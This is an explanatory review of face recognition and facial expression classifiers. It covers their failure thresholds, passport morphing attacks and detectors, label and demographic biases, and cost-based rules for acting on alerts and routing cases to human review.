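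VGG-Face tolerated the most change overall. Some levels of damage had no effect on it but severely reduced matching in other algorithms. OpenBR did better than several of the deep networks in most experiments, although many algorithms easily beat it on ordinary test sets. Most surprisingly, matching fell sharply for FaceNet, OpenFace and OpenBR as the rendered eyes closed in a blink, while VGG-Face and slmsimple were unaffected.

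FaceNet and OpenFace were both meant to re-create a Google system, also called FaceNet. On LFW, FaceNet had an accuracy of 0.992 and OpenFace 0.929. Under graded changes, however, FaceNet failed well before the other algorithms, including OpenFace, in most cases. The researchers compared the two programs' code and training data and found that FaceNet's training set left out difficult pictures, such as silhouettes and partly covered faces, so the network could not learn to handle them. They consider this the most likely cause. However, the two programs also had different network designs and different software for finding and aligning the face, and nobody retrained either network to test which difference was responsible.

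The cut-offs make it hard to apply the results to an installed system. According to the published pseudocode, the program compares the starting set with itself, so each photograph gets a perfect score against its own copy. Any cut-off just below a perfect score produces no errors unless two faces are duplicates, and the program gives priority to high cut-offs. Two separate photographs of one person never score perfectly, so the chosen cut-offs may have been far stricter than a border gate could use. This could explain why a blink caused so many failures.

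Strict cut-offs could also change which algorithm looks best. Suppose a blink lowers network A's score from 1.00 to 0.97 and network B's from 1.00 to 0.93. With the cut-off at 0.95 for both, only A passes. But if pairs of different people score up to 0.94 in A and never more than 0.60 in B, B could use a much lower cut-off and would be the better system. It would be fairer to set each algorithm's cut-off to give the same false match rate, as NIST does in its tests.

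Richard Webster and colleagues also tested 14 people. Each person saw a face for 50 milliseconds (200 for rendered heads), then half a second of coloured noise, and then chose the most similar of three faces. People did well on the photographs but struggled with the rendered heads, which looked more alike. For blur and falling contrast, their results showed signs of the same pattern as the algorithms'.

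The comparison between people and algorithms is weak because their tasks differed. People had to remember a face they had barely seen and choose one of the three options even if none looked right. The algorithms had both images in full, but a match counted only if its score reached the cut-off. The researchers chose the pictures to keep people from scoring perfectly, so the human scores partly reflect that choice. With three trials per person, each human data point is based on 42 answers. At 80% correct, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

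### False non-matches in newer systems

These 2018 results are too old to apply to current products. In slides from about 2024 (*NIST Symposium*), Grother, Ngan and Watson track the algorithms of one company, Rank One Computing. At a false match rate of one in a million, the algorithms' false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023.

The slides also compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One scored the pair so low that 48% of pairs of different people would score at least as high. Algorithms from 2021 and 2022 gave strong matches, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

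Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (May 2026) reports that five leading developers have markedly reduced their miss rates over the past seven years. But lower average miss rates don't show which changes to a face still cause failures. *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch, 2025) lists pose, lighting, expression and ageing as critical factors.

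Ageing is the easiest of these to turn into a failure threshold, because an operator usually knows how old a passport photograph is. Slides by Grother and colleagues give results for a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI that searched for people in a database of 1.6 million. With ten years between photographs, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males in one age group. This group were evidently teenagers when first photographed, since the slides describe men as easier to recognise except in the teenage years. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Plotting false non-matches against years elapsed for each age group would show how long a photograph remains usable.

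### Why one photograph can match two people

If an agency prints a morph of two people's faces in a passport, both people may be able to use it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) explains that a border officer will see a resemblance to whichever person presents the passport, and a face recognition system will calculate a similarity high enough to let that person through.

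The system can make this mistake even if it separates the two people perfectly. Many systems treat each template as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and measure the similarity of two templates by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Suppose Ana and Ben are strangers whose arrows are at right angles. Two photographs of the same person typically score 0.75, and the cut-off is 0.40. An even blend of Ana and Ben might have an arrow halfway between theirs, 45° from each, and the cosine of 45° is 0.71. A new photograph of Ana differs somewhat from the one in the blend, which lowers the score further:

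$0.75 \times 0.71 = 0.53$

(This assumes that whatever changed between Ana's two photographs has made her neither more nor less like Ben.)

| Comparison | Similarity score | Result at a cut-off of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| New photo of Ana and old photo of Ana | 0.75 | match |
| New photo of Ana and old photo of Ben | 0 | no match |
| New photo of Ana and the morph | 0.53 | match |
| New photo of Ben and the morph | 0.53 | match |

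On a continuum from Ana to Ben, the score for Ana falls as the score for Ben rises, and around the middle both scores are above the cut-off. If the operator raises the cut-off to 0.60, no image on the continuum matches both people, but the gate will also reject honest travellers whose old passport photographs score only 0.55.

The example also suggests why a better system can remain vulnerable. Suppose a new version copes better with ageing and lighting, so that two photographs of the same person typically score 0.90. The morph's score then rises too, to 0.64. The new version could work with a stricter cut-off that excludes morphs. However, operators often choose a cut-off by how rarely it lets strangers match, and strangers score far lower than morphs do. (In a real network, the morph's arrow may not lie exactly halfway.)

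NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures the share of morphs that match both people blended in them, at a cut-off that gives a false match rate of one in 10,000. In slides from November 2022, NIST highlighted two algorithms. One accepted 24% of morphs for both people and had a false non-match rate below 1%. The other accepted 11% but had a false non-match rate of 2.4%, so it resisted morphs better but rejected honest users more often.

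Biometric Update reports from a talk by Mei Ngan of NIST that, by May 2026, the five leading developers had improved little, if at all, in their resistance to morphs over the seven years in which their ordinary miss rates fell. However, early research by Annalisa Franco, described in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, suggests that face recognition systems are getting better at dealing with morphs, although the morphs are also improving.

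The two findings may be compatible because they are based on different measures. Franco's measure counts how many recognition attempts succeed with a morph and on how many different systems. A morph would score lower on her measure if several weaker systems stopped accepting it, even if the five leading systems accepted it as before.

Ngan also hopes that the morphing problem may go away if developers focus on telling twins apart. This is plausible because a system that can tell twins apart must reject close lookalikes, and a morph is a close lookalike of the right person.

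### How much of a person must remain

People can recognise several individuals in one blended face. In one series of experiments, researchers morphed increasing numbers of faces together to find when recognition fails. From memory alone, participants could identify half of the people in a three-person morph. With visual information as well, they could recognise two of the three. If each face contributed equally, a third of a person's appearance was often enough to recognise them.

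These rates cannot be compared directly with a 75% threshold, because the significance of getting half of the people right depends on how many candidates a participant could choose from. Someone who picks three names at random from a list of six will also get half of the people right on average.

The invented system that compared Ana and Ben would reach its limit at about the same point as people. For an equal blend of *n* strangers, the typical score for each person is 0.75/√*n*, which gives 0.43 for three people and 0.38 for four. With a cut-off of 0.40, a three-person morph would match all three people, but a four-person morph would match none. The agreement with the human results is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but the example shows how to state an identity threshold in the same form for people and machines, as the smallest share of a person that still produces recognition.

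Border officers nearly always check the passports of strangers, which is a different task from recognising a known person in a blend. Ngan and Grother illustrate the difference with two morphs. People easily detect the morph of two well-known faces because they notice a resemblance to both. The other combines two people most viewers have never seen, so it looks like a photograph of another unknown person.

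### How well people detect morphs

Experiments on strangers' faces use one of two tasks. In a matching task, participants decide whether two pictures show the same person, and a morph succeeds if they accept it as a match. In a detection task, they decide whether a picture is a morph.

In a 2017 matching task, Robertson and colleagues asked participants to judge seven pairs of photographs of the same person, seven pairs of different people, and 35 pairs in which one photograph was a morph containing a varying amount of the person in the other. *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (2022) reports that participants who did not know about morphs accepted 68% of the 50/50 morphs as matches, while those the researchers had warned accepted 21%.

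Two more experiments used better morphs. In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) used morphs comparable in quality to those criminals might use. In *Perceptual and computational detection of face morphing*, Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid (2021) made high-quality morphs from passport-style photographs of people of different ages, races and sexes, and gave participants both kinds of task.

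Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) list figures from these and other experiments in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* and report an experiment of their own. They analysed the answers of 227 people, 83 of whom described themselves as experts or professionals. The pictures included morphs, face swaps (one person's face placed on another's head) and retouched portraits. In the pair task, participants saw a genuine and a manipulated picture side by side for eight seconds and chose the manipulated one. In the ABX task, A and B were labelled examples of a genuine and a manipulated picture.

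| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues, without a warning | matching | accepted 68% of even blends |
| Robertson and colleagues, with a warning | matching | accepted 21% of even blends |
| Kramer and colleagues, live test | matching | accepted 49% of morphs |
| Nightingale and colleagues, no guidance | detection, one picture | 54% correct |
| Nightingale and colleagues, guidance and feedback | detection, one picture | 60% correct |
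| Nichols and colleagues | detection, pair | 75% correct |
| Nichols and colleagues | detection, ABX | 63% correct |

Part of the warning's apparently impressive effect may be a bias towards rejecting every pair, including genuine ones. Nichols and colleagues add that the design gave participants an extra answer option, and that there is no established way to correct the scores for it.

In a conference abstract about the same project, Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid (2020) report *d′*, which measures sensitivity separately from bias. It was 0.21 without guidance and 0.53 after participants had learned which artefacts to look for and received feedback. An unbiased observer with a *d′* of 0.21 would be right about 54% of the time, so the low score reflects difficulty detecting morphs rather than a reluctance to say "morph".

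Image quality probably explains much of the disagreement between experiments. Robertson and colleagues trained people in 2018 on pairs of one genuine picture and one morph, and the trainees chose correctly 89% of the time. When Kramer and colleagues repeated the exercise with better morphs, the figure was 51%, barely above guessing, and training did not help their participants. Training can teach people to look for faults such as overlapping hairlines, but this only helps when the morph has them.

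The same explanation applies to the relatively good result in the pair task, 75% correct. A *d′* of 0.21 would produce only about 56% correct with two pictures, so the easier task cannot account for the difference. Nichols and colleagues included face swaps and other manipulations that they had classed as easy. They attribute the low sensitivity in the work of Nightingale and colleagues to high-quality morphs of similar-looking people selected by computer. The 75% is an average over morphs, swaps and retouched pictures, so it is not a detection rate for morphs alone.

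In the ABX task, participants recognised 68% of the manipulated photographs but also called 46% of the genuine ones manipulated. Their accuracy was lower in this task, but their ability to tell manipulated photographs from genuine ones was almost the same in both tasks, with *d′* values of 1.07 and 1.02 after adjusting for task difficulty.

Professional experience made little difference. Specialised professionals were right on 74.6% of the pairs, compared with 76% for people with only basic experience. Individual scores ranged from 41% to 96%, which Nichols and colleagues interpret as wide variation in ability, but some of that range is due to chance. With 27 trials at 75% correct, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the observed figure was 11. If chance and ability vary independently, the standard deviation of true ability was nearer 7 points.

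Nichols and colleagues also tried to fit a psychometric function. Their stimulus level was a score from ArcFace, a face recognition network, that compared each manipulated picture with its genuine source. They report a detection threshold of 0.493, but they describe the score as a similarity in one part of the paper and as a distance in another, so it is unclear whether detection should become easier above or below the threshold. The score also measures how much the identity has changed, not how visible the editing is. A skilful face swap changes the identity completely, yet a viewer who has never seen either person may notice nothing. A better stimulus level would be the strength of a known fault, such as a double edge at the hairline, increased in equal steps.

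Nightingale and colleagues found that modern face recognition software also struggled to distinguish a person from a morph containing that person. Kramer and colleagues, however, found that a simple computer model did better than people.

### Software that looks for morphs

A morph detector is a separate program that scores how likely a photograph is to be a blend. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the suspect photograph only. Two-image detectors compare it with a trusted picture of the person, such as one just taken at a border gate.

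According to Ngan and Grother, single-image detectors work well on morphs from a program whose output was in their training data, but are often very poor on unfamiliar kinds. Two-image detectors are more consistent because they usually build on face recognition and use information about identity, which does not depend on how the morph was made. In the invented example, Ana's new photograph scored 0.53 against the morph and 0.75 against her own old picture. A low score alone does not prove that an image is a morph, because a genuine but outdated photograph could produce the same score. A good two-image detector therefore has to learn to distinguish the changes that blending makes to a template from those caused by ageing or poor lighting.

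Fordham's *NIST releases article to combat face morph detection* summarises the figures that accompanied NIST's guidance in August 2025. At a false detection rate of 1%, a single-image detector could find every morph of a familiar kind, but accuracy could fall to 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. Two-image detectors found 72% to 90% of morphs. Biometric Update reports that, in May 2026, one of the leading two-image detectors caught roughly 72% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%. NIST adds new kinds of morph to its test as they appear, most recently two made with diffusion models, so results from different years may come from different versions of the test.

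A false alarm rate of 1% is high for a passport office. Nobody knows how common morphs are, but suppose that one application in 10,000 contains one. In a year with a million applications, the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs. It would also flag about 10,000 genuine photographs, or 40 per working day, so only about one alarm in 140 would be real. NIST's main results table uses a stricter false detection rate of 0.3%, which would reduce the false alarms to about 3,000, but the detector would miss more morphs.

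Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport agency might set the morph detector's cut-off by how many cases its staff can investigate each day. At an automated border gate, the detector's false alarms add to the face recognition system's own rejections. One option they describe is to compensate by making face recognition slightly less strict, which would also let more impostors through. Ngan suggested in 2026 that detectors might first run in the background, with staff checking later whether the flagged photographs were morphs.

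Investigators can also search a database with the suspect photograph. An ordinary portrait should produce a high score for one person, whereas a morph may produce high scores for two. Preventing applicants from supplying their own pictures is the more reliable defence. The risk falls significantly, whatever software the agency uses, when an official takes the photograph or the agency can otherwise trust how it was taken.

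### Face pairs on which networks disagree

Face recognition systems differ in which morphs they accept, and a test on randomly chosen faces can miss these differences. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (May 2026), Guo, Schütt and colleagues compared networks on pairs of faces designed to make the networks disagree. One network might treat the two faces in such a "controversial" pair as nearly identical while another treats them as very different.

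The six networks had the same basic design but different training. Two learned to identify people, and two learned to compress and reconstruct pictures. In each pair, one network was trained on real photographs of faces and the other on computer-generated faces. The fifth learned to work out the shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting of a computer-generated face, a task called inverse rendering. The sixth learned to classify everyday objects.

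The study had 864 online participants. On each screen, a participant arranged six pairs of faces from "same person" to most different. The researchers used rank correlation to compare this order with each network's. A network that matched the participant's order exactly would score 1, and one that swapped only two neighbouring pairs would score 0.94.

With randomly chosen, computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks were about equally good at predicting people's judgements. With controversial pairs, the two networks that had learned to identify or reconstruct generated faces did significantly worse than the other four. They did worse than networks trained on real photographs even though the test faces, like their own training faces, were generated.

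When the two faces in a pair were at different angles, the best predictors for controversial pairs were the inverse-rendering network and the network trained to reconstruct real photographs. On photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify real people beat all five others even with random pairs, although it had been among the weakest on random pairs of generated faces in different poses. A network's resemblance to human perception can therefore change with the type of face, so a good result on one type is weak evidence about another.

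None of the networks fully explained people's judgements of the front-facing pairs. Their correlations with those judgements stayed below the noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given how much people disagree with one another. The gap was wider for controversial pairs than for random ones, so the results on random pairs had overstated how closely the networks matched people.

Guo and colleagues measured how similarities were ranked, not match decisions, so their experiment gives no false match rate or failure threshold. A version of the experiment for installed systems would need image pairs that one system accepts and another rejects, each at its normal cut-off. Morphs would suit this because a continuum from one person to another contains images close to every system's cut-off. If people judged the same images, researchers could see whether a system that resists morphs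 is rejecting faces that people also find wrong or photographs that people would accept as genuine.

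## What moves a classifier's threshold

Classifiers trained on actors' strong expressions make many more errors on non-actors' faces than classifiers trained on non-actors do. Biased labels can also change how readily a classifier calls a face happy. Experiments support both causes, although none of them fitted psychometric functions. A large share of neutral faces in training and the lack of a baseline for each person are also plausible causes, but the support for them is mainly arithmetic.

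### Strong, posed training faces

A training set of only neutral faces and full smiles doesn't show where between them a smile begins. Suppose the lip corners rise by 0% to 10% of their full range in the neutral photographs and by 70% to 100% in the smiles. Any boundary between 10% and 70% separates the two groups perfectly, and the middle of that gap is 40%. If the set also includes smiles as weak as 30%, the boundary has to be below 30%, and the middle of the gap moves to 20%, which still puts strong smiles on the correct side.

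Büdenbender and colleagues found that classifiers trained on actors lost accuracy when they judged students untrained in acting, which fits this account. They also trained the same three kinds of classifier on the students and tested these on both groups.

| Training faces | Correct on actors | Correct on students |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 83–87% | 53–70% |
| Students | 83–87% | 86–93% |

The student-trained versions did as well on actors as the actor-trained versions did, so classifiers don't simply do best on the collection they were trained on.

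The three actor-trained classifiers also failed on different expressions. The decision tree recognised 86% of the students' surprised faces, compared with 15% for the random forest and 17% for the neural network. But the tree recognised only 35% of their joyful faces. One would expect this if the training photographs leave a wide gap and each algorithm puts its boundary in a different part of that gap.

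However, *What's in a face* (Höfling, Alpers and colleagues, 2022) compared 70 untrained people with 70 trained actors, and Büdenbender and colleagues report that such faces differ in their pattern of movements as well as in intensity. A cleaner experiment would train two classifiers on the same actors, one on full expressions only and the other on an equal number of images at all intensities. Testing both on recordings of other people's weak expressions would prevent the second classifier from benefiting from morphing artefacts.

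In *Data Augmentation via Face Morphing for Recognizing Intensities of Facial Emotions*, Huang, Hsu and Fu (2023) gave networks additional training on morphs, which made them more sensitive to differences in intensity. That is encouraging, but it does not guarantee a lower threshold for naming the emotion. Instead of using morphs, *Direct Classification of Emotional Intensity* (2020) takes extra training clips from real faces as they move from neutral to a full expression.

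*Peak-Piloted Deep Network for Facial Expression Recognition* (2016) reports effect sizes for a related method. During training, the network receives a frame with a weak expression and the frame with the strongest expression from the same film. A penalty that grows with the difference between the network's features for the two frames moves the weak frame's features towards the strong frame's, but not the reverse. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on two collections of filmed expressions, CK+ and Oulu-CASIA.

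| Test faces | Ordinary training | Paired training | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+, weak | 78.1% | 83.4% | 24% |
| CK+, strongest | 99.0% | 99.3% | 33% |
| Oulu-CASIA, weak | 64.6% | 68.0% | 9% |
| Oulu-CASIA, strongest | 79.2% | 84.6% | 26% |

On CK+, the gain on weak faces looks like a lower threshold, but the strongest faces had almost no room to improve (their gain amounts to about one picture). On Oulu-CASIA, the gain was larger on the strongest faces than on the weak ones, so the method seems to have improved accuracy in general. Both networks were trained on weak frames, so the table shows the effect of pairing frames, not of adding weak faces. Neither network had a "neutral" label, so the test could not measure how often they would miss an expression altogether.

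Newer image-editing methods could separate the strength of an expression from its form. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) edits each neutral photograph into 12 versions, adding one facial movement to each. If researchers added the same movement at several strengths, they could train two classifiers on faces that differ only in how far the brow or mouth has moved.

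### One label for each face

Most training sets label each face with a single emotion, even when people disagree about which emotion it shows. Kawamura (2024) argues in *MIDAS* that single labels suit everyday expressions badly because these can mix several emotions at different intensities. Kawamura proposes soft labels, which divide the label among the emotions.

Suppose four out of ten raters call a face fearful and six call it neutral. The single label is "neutral", whereas the soft label is 40% fear and 60% neutral. A classifier that learned the single labels perfectly would give this face a fear probability of 0, and one that learned the soft labels perfectly would give it 0.4. If the readout takes the most probable label, both classifiers would still switch to "fear" at the same point on a continuum from neutral to fear, where half of the raters do. Their thresholds would differ only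 under another cut-off. At 0.8, for example, the soft-label classifier would not report fear until 80% of raters saw it.

Single labels are therefore a less certain cause of high thresholds than they first appear. Because real networks learn imperfectly, testing this requires training one network twice on the same photographs, once with single labels and once with soft ones, and measuring both versions on the same morphs. The source of the label also matters. In the paired-training experiment, weak frames had the emotion label of the whole film, even if a viewer would have called them neutral. Such labels should lower the threshold but may cause more false alarms on neutral faces.

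The evidence that systematically biased labels matter is better. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used software to find faces with the same movements, then compared how annotators had labelled women and men. In ExpW, a collection of 91,793 faces from the web, 77% of women with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks were labelled "happy", compared with 66% of men. Labels in the other web collections also skewed toward "happy" for women and "angry" for men.

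Chen and Joo found no significant gap in two laboratory collections, but both were small. In one, the same comparison gave 49% for women and 38% for men, a gap about as large as in ExpW. The matching is also imperfect. The software was equally accurate for both sexes, but it could still have made opposite errors, such as missing more smiles in men and detecting more false ones in women.

Chen and Joo then trained a network on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each sex were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. When they randomly changed enough training labels to remove the bias, the gap shrank from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. The labels may not have been the only change, because they describe balancing the relabelled training set by sex and facial movement, but not the original one.

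A second experiment left the labels alone and added a penalty that made the network treat faces with the same movements alike. The average gap over five runs fell from 5.9 to 0.6 points in one network and from 7.9 to 2.8 in another. The first result is noisy, with a reported variation between runs of 3.5 points before the correction and 2.0 after it, but the gap fell in both networks. None of the test faces were graded, so the results show a bias towards "happy" for women but do not locate the threshold for either sex.

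### How common "neutral" is in training

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, they depend on how common each label was in training. The hypothetical program with an anger-minus-neutral logit of 10*x* − 4 has a threshold of 40% intensity. If its training set had contained four times as many neutral faces but was otherwise the same, the odds of anger would be a quarter as high for every face. This would raise the threshold to 54%, as did the readout that required a probability of 0.8. Half as many neutral faces would instead lower the threshold to about 33%. The program would be equally good at telling anger from neutral in either case, because all its scores would shift by the same amount and the faces would stay in the same order.

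This is a prediction from probability theory, not an experimental result. To test it, a researcher could train the same network several times, changing only the weight given to the neutral photographs. Adding new neutral photographs would confound the test, since the added variety might improve the network's sensitivity. If the prediction is right, more weight on "neutral" will raise the threshold and reduce false alarms, while the area under the ROC curve stays about the same.

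Commercial programs seem to lean towards "neutral", at least on standard photographs. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* reports that Azure, Face++ and FaceReader all recognised neutral faces better than people did. But this could have other causes, and Büdenbender and colleagues point out that how such programs are trained is usually proprietary.

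### A resting face that looks angry

A naturally low brow looks like part of an angry expression even when the face is at rest. In an invented example, Rosa's resting face shows no anger, while Jonas's low brow has the same effect on the hypothetical program as 25% anger. Rosa's score at rest is −4, and Jonas's is 10 × 0.25 − 4, or −1.5. If Jonas's brow can move as far as Rosa's, his score reaches zero when he is only 15% of the way from his own neutral face to full anger, compared with 40% for Rosa.

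Subtracting each person's resting score removes the difference. The corrected score is 10*x* for both people, so with a cut-off of 4 the program starts reporting anger at 40% for each.

A low brow may have less room to move, though. Suppose Jonas at full anger looks no angrier than Rosa does, so his expression covers only the remaining 75% of the range. His score is then 10(0.25 + 0.75*x*) − 4.

| Person | Threshold with the absolute score | Threshold relative to the resting face |
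|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40% | 40% |
| Jonas, full movement | 15% | 40% |
| Jonas, limited movement | 20% | 53% |

In the last case, subtraction overcorrects, so the program misses anger in Jonas that it would report in Rosa. Dividing by each person's own range would solve this, but it requires a picture of the person's full expression as well as a neutral one.

*Action Units Recognition Using Improved Pairwise Deep Architecture* (2021) describes two earlier corrections that do not need a separate neutral photograph. One subtracts the median of a person's facial measurements, which assumes the person is neutral in many of the images. The other subtracts a low percentile of the person's predicted intensities. The median would work badly for someone who smiles throughout an interview, because the smile would become the baseline. *Direct Classification of Emotional Intensity* uses a third approach,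 which continues training the network on a new person's neutral face before analysing that person's smiles.

These methods show that developers take the problem seriously, but the size of the effect depends on how much resting faces vary. FaceReader's average neutral score of 90% on Lewinski's actors suggests that it rates few posed neutral faces as strongly emotional. A resting face can still shift the threshold without reaching the cut-off, as Jonas's does. Subtracting each actor's score at 0% from their other KDEF-dyn scores would test this directly for FACET, by showing whether the actors' switching levels move closer together. Krumhuber and colleagues ran FACET without baseline correction, so their clips could also be used to compare results with the correction on and off.

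### Age, sex and race

A classifier can do worse on one group of faces because its threshold is higher for that group or because it is less accurate at every intensity. The two problems can look the same in an ordinary test. The table uses invented Weibull curves, with a guess rate of zero for simplicity.

| Expression intensity | Reference group | Group with a shifted threshold | Group with a general loss |
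|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% correct | 15% correct | 33% correct |
| 50% | 97% correct | 73% correct | 74% correct |
| 100% | 98% correct | 98% correct | 75% correct |

A test at 50% intensity cannot distinguish the last two groups, and a test at full intensity would miss the shifted threshold altogether.

Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, tested FaceReader 9 and the open-source program DeepFace on posed expressions from two Western and two Taiwanese collections. They kept only photographs with at least 90% agreement between raters. FaceReader was right on 99.6% of the Western faces and 89.0% of the East Asian ones, although it used its East Asian model for them. DeepFace scored 87.1% and 76.5%, respectively.

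These averages understate the gap, because 58% of the East Asian pictures showed happiness, the easiest expression to recognise, compared with 41% of the Western ones. Weighting the four analysed expressions equally doubles FaceReader's gap from about 11 points to 22. It recognised 96% of the happy East Asian faces but only 65% of the angry and 59% of the sad ones.

The errors on clear, posed faces look more like a general loss of accuracy for anger and sadness than a shifted threshold. But raters can agree about a fairly weak expression, so matching faces on agreement does not match them on intensity. The agreement filter was also weaker for one Taiwanese collection, where it compared the average ratings of four groups of people. FaceReader did worst on that collection, getting 78% correct compared with 93% on the other. The effect of race is therefore hard to separate from differences between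 the collections. Morph continua with endpoints that people rate as equally strong would be a much better test.

Both programs also did worse on older East Asian faces than on young ones. FaceReader's accuracy was 77% on older faces and 92% on young ones, and DeepFace's was 61% and 80%. Only 88 of the faces were older, and 12 of those were angry. Older people may also display weaker expressions. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), which tries to reduce age bias in classifiers, notes that age-related differences in muscle activation can change an expression's intensity. Unless older and young faces are matched for intensity, the lower accuracy on older faces could be due to their expressions as much as to the classifier.

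Age made less difference in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, which compared FaceReader 7 with human coders of facial movement. Precision, the share of FaceReader's detections that the coders confirmed, was slightly lower for older faces. The other measures showed no age effect, possibly because the two groups were too close in age.

Li and colleagues found no difference between male and female faces for either program. This is compatible with Chen and Joo's results, because a bias towards "happy" for women makes a classifier more accurate on happy women and less accurate on women with other expressions, so overall accuracy may not change. A small shift in threshold is also hard to detect with clear, posed expressions.

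In an experiment cited by Chen and Joo, Denton and colleagues controlled the face more closely. They used a generative model to remove a person's beard or add make-up while trying to keep everything else the same, and a smile classifier became more likely to label the face "smiling". This is good evidence that features unrelated to the smile can move a classifier's score, if the edits did not also alter the mouth. Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in the "happy" labels, but most of the faces in their collections were white.

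Age may affect the threshold by changing how the resting face looks. *What Facial Appearance Reveals Over Time* assumes that signs of ageing can resemble emotional expressions, as a permanent crease between the brows might resemble a frown. A classifier that mistook such creases for anger would report anger at too low an intensity in older people and raise more false alarms on their neutral faces. Subtracting each person's resting-face score should reduce this age difference. If the classifier still did worse on older faces after the correction, with expressions matched for intensity, a lack of older faces in its training set would be a more likely explanation.

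## What the thresholds mean for relying on these systems

An operator can use a measured curve to decide which of a system's answers to act on. The decision also depends on how common the expression is, how much harm each kind of error does and how well people check the output. Even a system that classifies displayed expressions perfectly may not reliably indicate what people feel, which is one reason the European Union bans emotion recognition at work and in education.

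### From a curve to a rule for use

Suppose tests put an anger classifier's 75% failure threshold at 40% intensity, with a 95% interval from 34% to 46%. A cautious operator would rely on it only for anger above 46% intensity. The operating range, the inputs for which tests support relying on the system, has other limits too. If every test face looked straight at the camera and was at least 100 pixels wide, the tests don't show how the classifier handles turned heads or smaller faces. A new version of a system needs a new test, and so does a different readout, because a VLM's printed answers and its probabilities can have different thresholds. Thresholds may also differ between groups of faces. A face recognition system that recognizes heavily blurred faces can still accept a passport photo that blends two people's faces.

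Software can measure the width, angle and sharpness of a face before classifying it, and withhold an answer if any of them is outside the range. It can't do this for intensity, because a face on a live camera has no morph level. The classifier's anger score is no substitute, since a faintly angry face and a neutral one may both score low. The absence of an alert therefore means only that the classifier found no strong anger, not that the face isn't angry. To find out how much this matters for a particular camera, people can rate the intensity of a sample of faces from it. If they rate most of the angry faces as weaker than a 46% morph, the classifier will be of little use there.

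When an expression is rare, many alerts can be false even inside the operating range. In an invented example, 5% of video frames show anger, and the classifier raises a false alert on 5% of the other frames. It detects 40% of weak anger and 95% of strong anger. The table shows the results for 10,000 frames if all the anger is weak and if all of it is strong.

| | All anger weak | All anger strong |
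|---|---|---|
| Angry frames | 500 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 200 | 475 |
| False alerts | 475 | 475 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 50% |

Half of the alerts are wrong even when the anger is strong, because frames without anger outnumber angry ones by 19 to one. With weak anger, the operator gets 475 false alerts and 200 correct ones. Switching the classifier off would then be better unless missing an angry frame does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a false alert.

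The same reasoning gives a cut-off. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alert, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that a face shows anger. An alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $pC_M$. An alert is therefore cheaper when

$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$

The cut-off should be 80% if a false alert is four times as harmful as a miss, and 20% if a miss is four times as harmful as a false alert.

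These cut-offs work only if the probability is accurate where the operator uses the classifier. Suppose half of the training pictures showed anger, and the classifier gives a face an 80% probability of anger, or odds of 4 to 1. On a camera where 5% of frames show anger, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even. The correct odds for the face are then 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

The operator can also send uncertain cases to a person for review. If a false alert counts as a loss of 10, a miss as 5 and a review as 1, the expected loss is lowest with an alert when the probability that one is warranted is above 90%, with silence when it is below 20%, and with review in between. For face recognition, Biometric Update reports that David White, a researcher at UNSW in Australia, recommends human review for at least some image pairs and has worked on a study that identified high and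 low certainty cut-offs.

That calculation assumes the reviewer is always right. According to the same article, passport officers are wrong about 20% of the time when they match faces, and about half the time when they compare an applicant with similar-looking faces that software has selected. If the reviewer in the example is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the probability, review is cheapest only when the probability is between 50% and 78%. If the reviewer is wrong half the time, review is never cheapest.

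### When people check the answers

A face recognition system's false matches become harder for people to catch as its cut-off gets stricter. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms would accept as matches. The false match rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 at the least strict cut-offs, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million at the strictest. Each of the 801 untrained reviewers judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's decisions.

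Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the least strict range and 21% of those from the strictest. Their sensitivity, *d′*, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Two strangers pass a strict cut-off only if the algorithm scores their faces as very similar, and people often seem to find such faces similar too.

A strict cut-off is still safer overall. In ten million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and a rate of one in 100,000 produces 100. At the miss rates above, reviewers would miss about 850 false matches in the first case and 21 in the second.

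The reviewers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because these were the hardest genuine pairs that each algorithm accepted, and seeing so many pairs of different people may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different". Reviewers did better with some algorithms than with others. At the strictest level, *d′* was 1.44 for one algorithm and 1.06 for another, but each algorithm had only three false matches at that level, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the gap.

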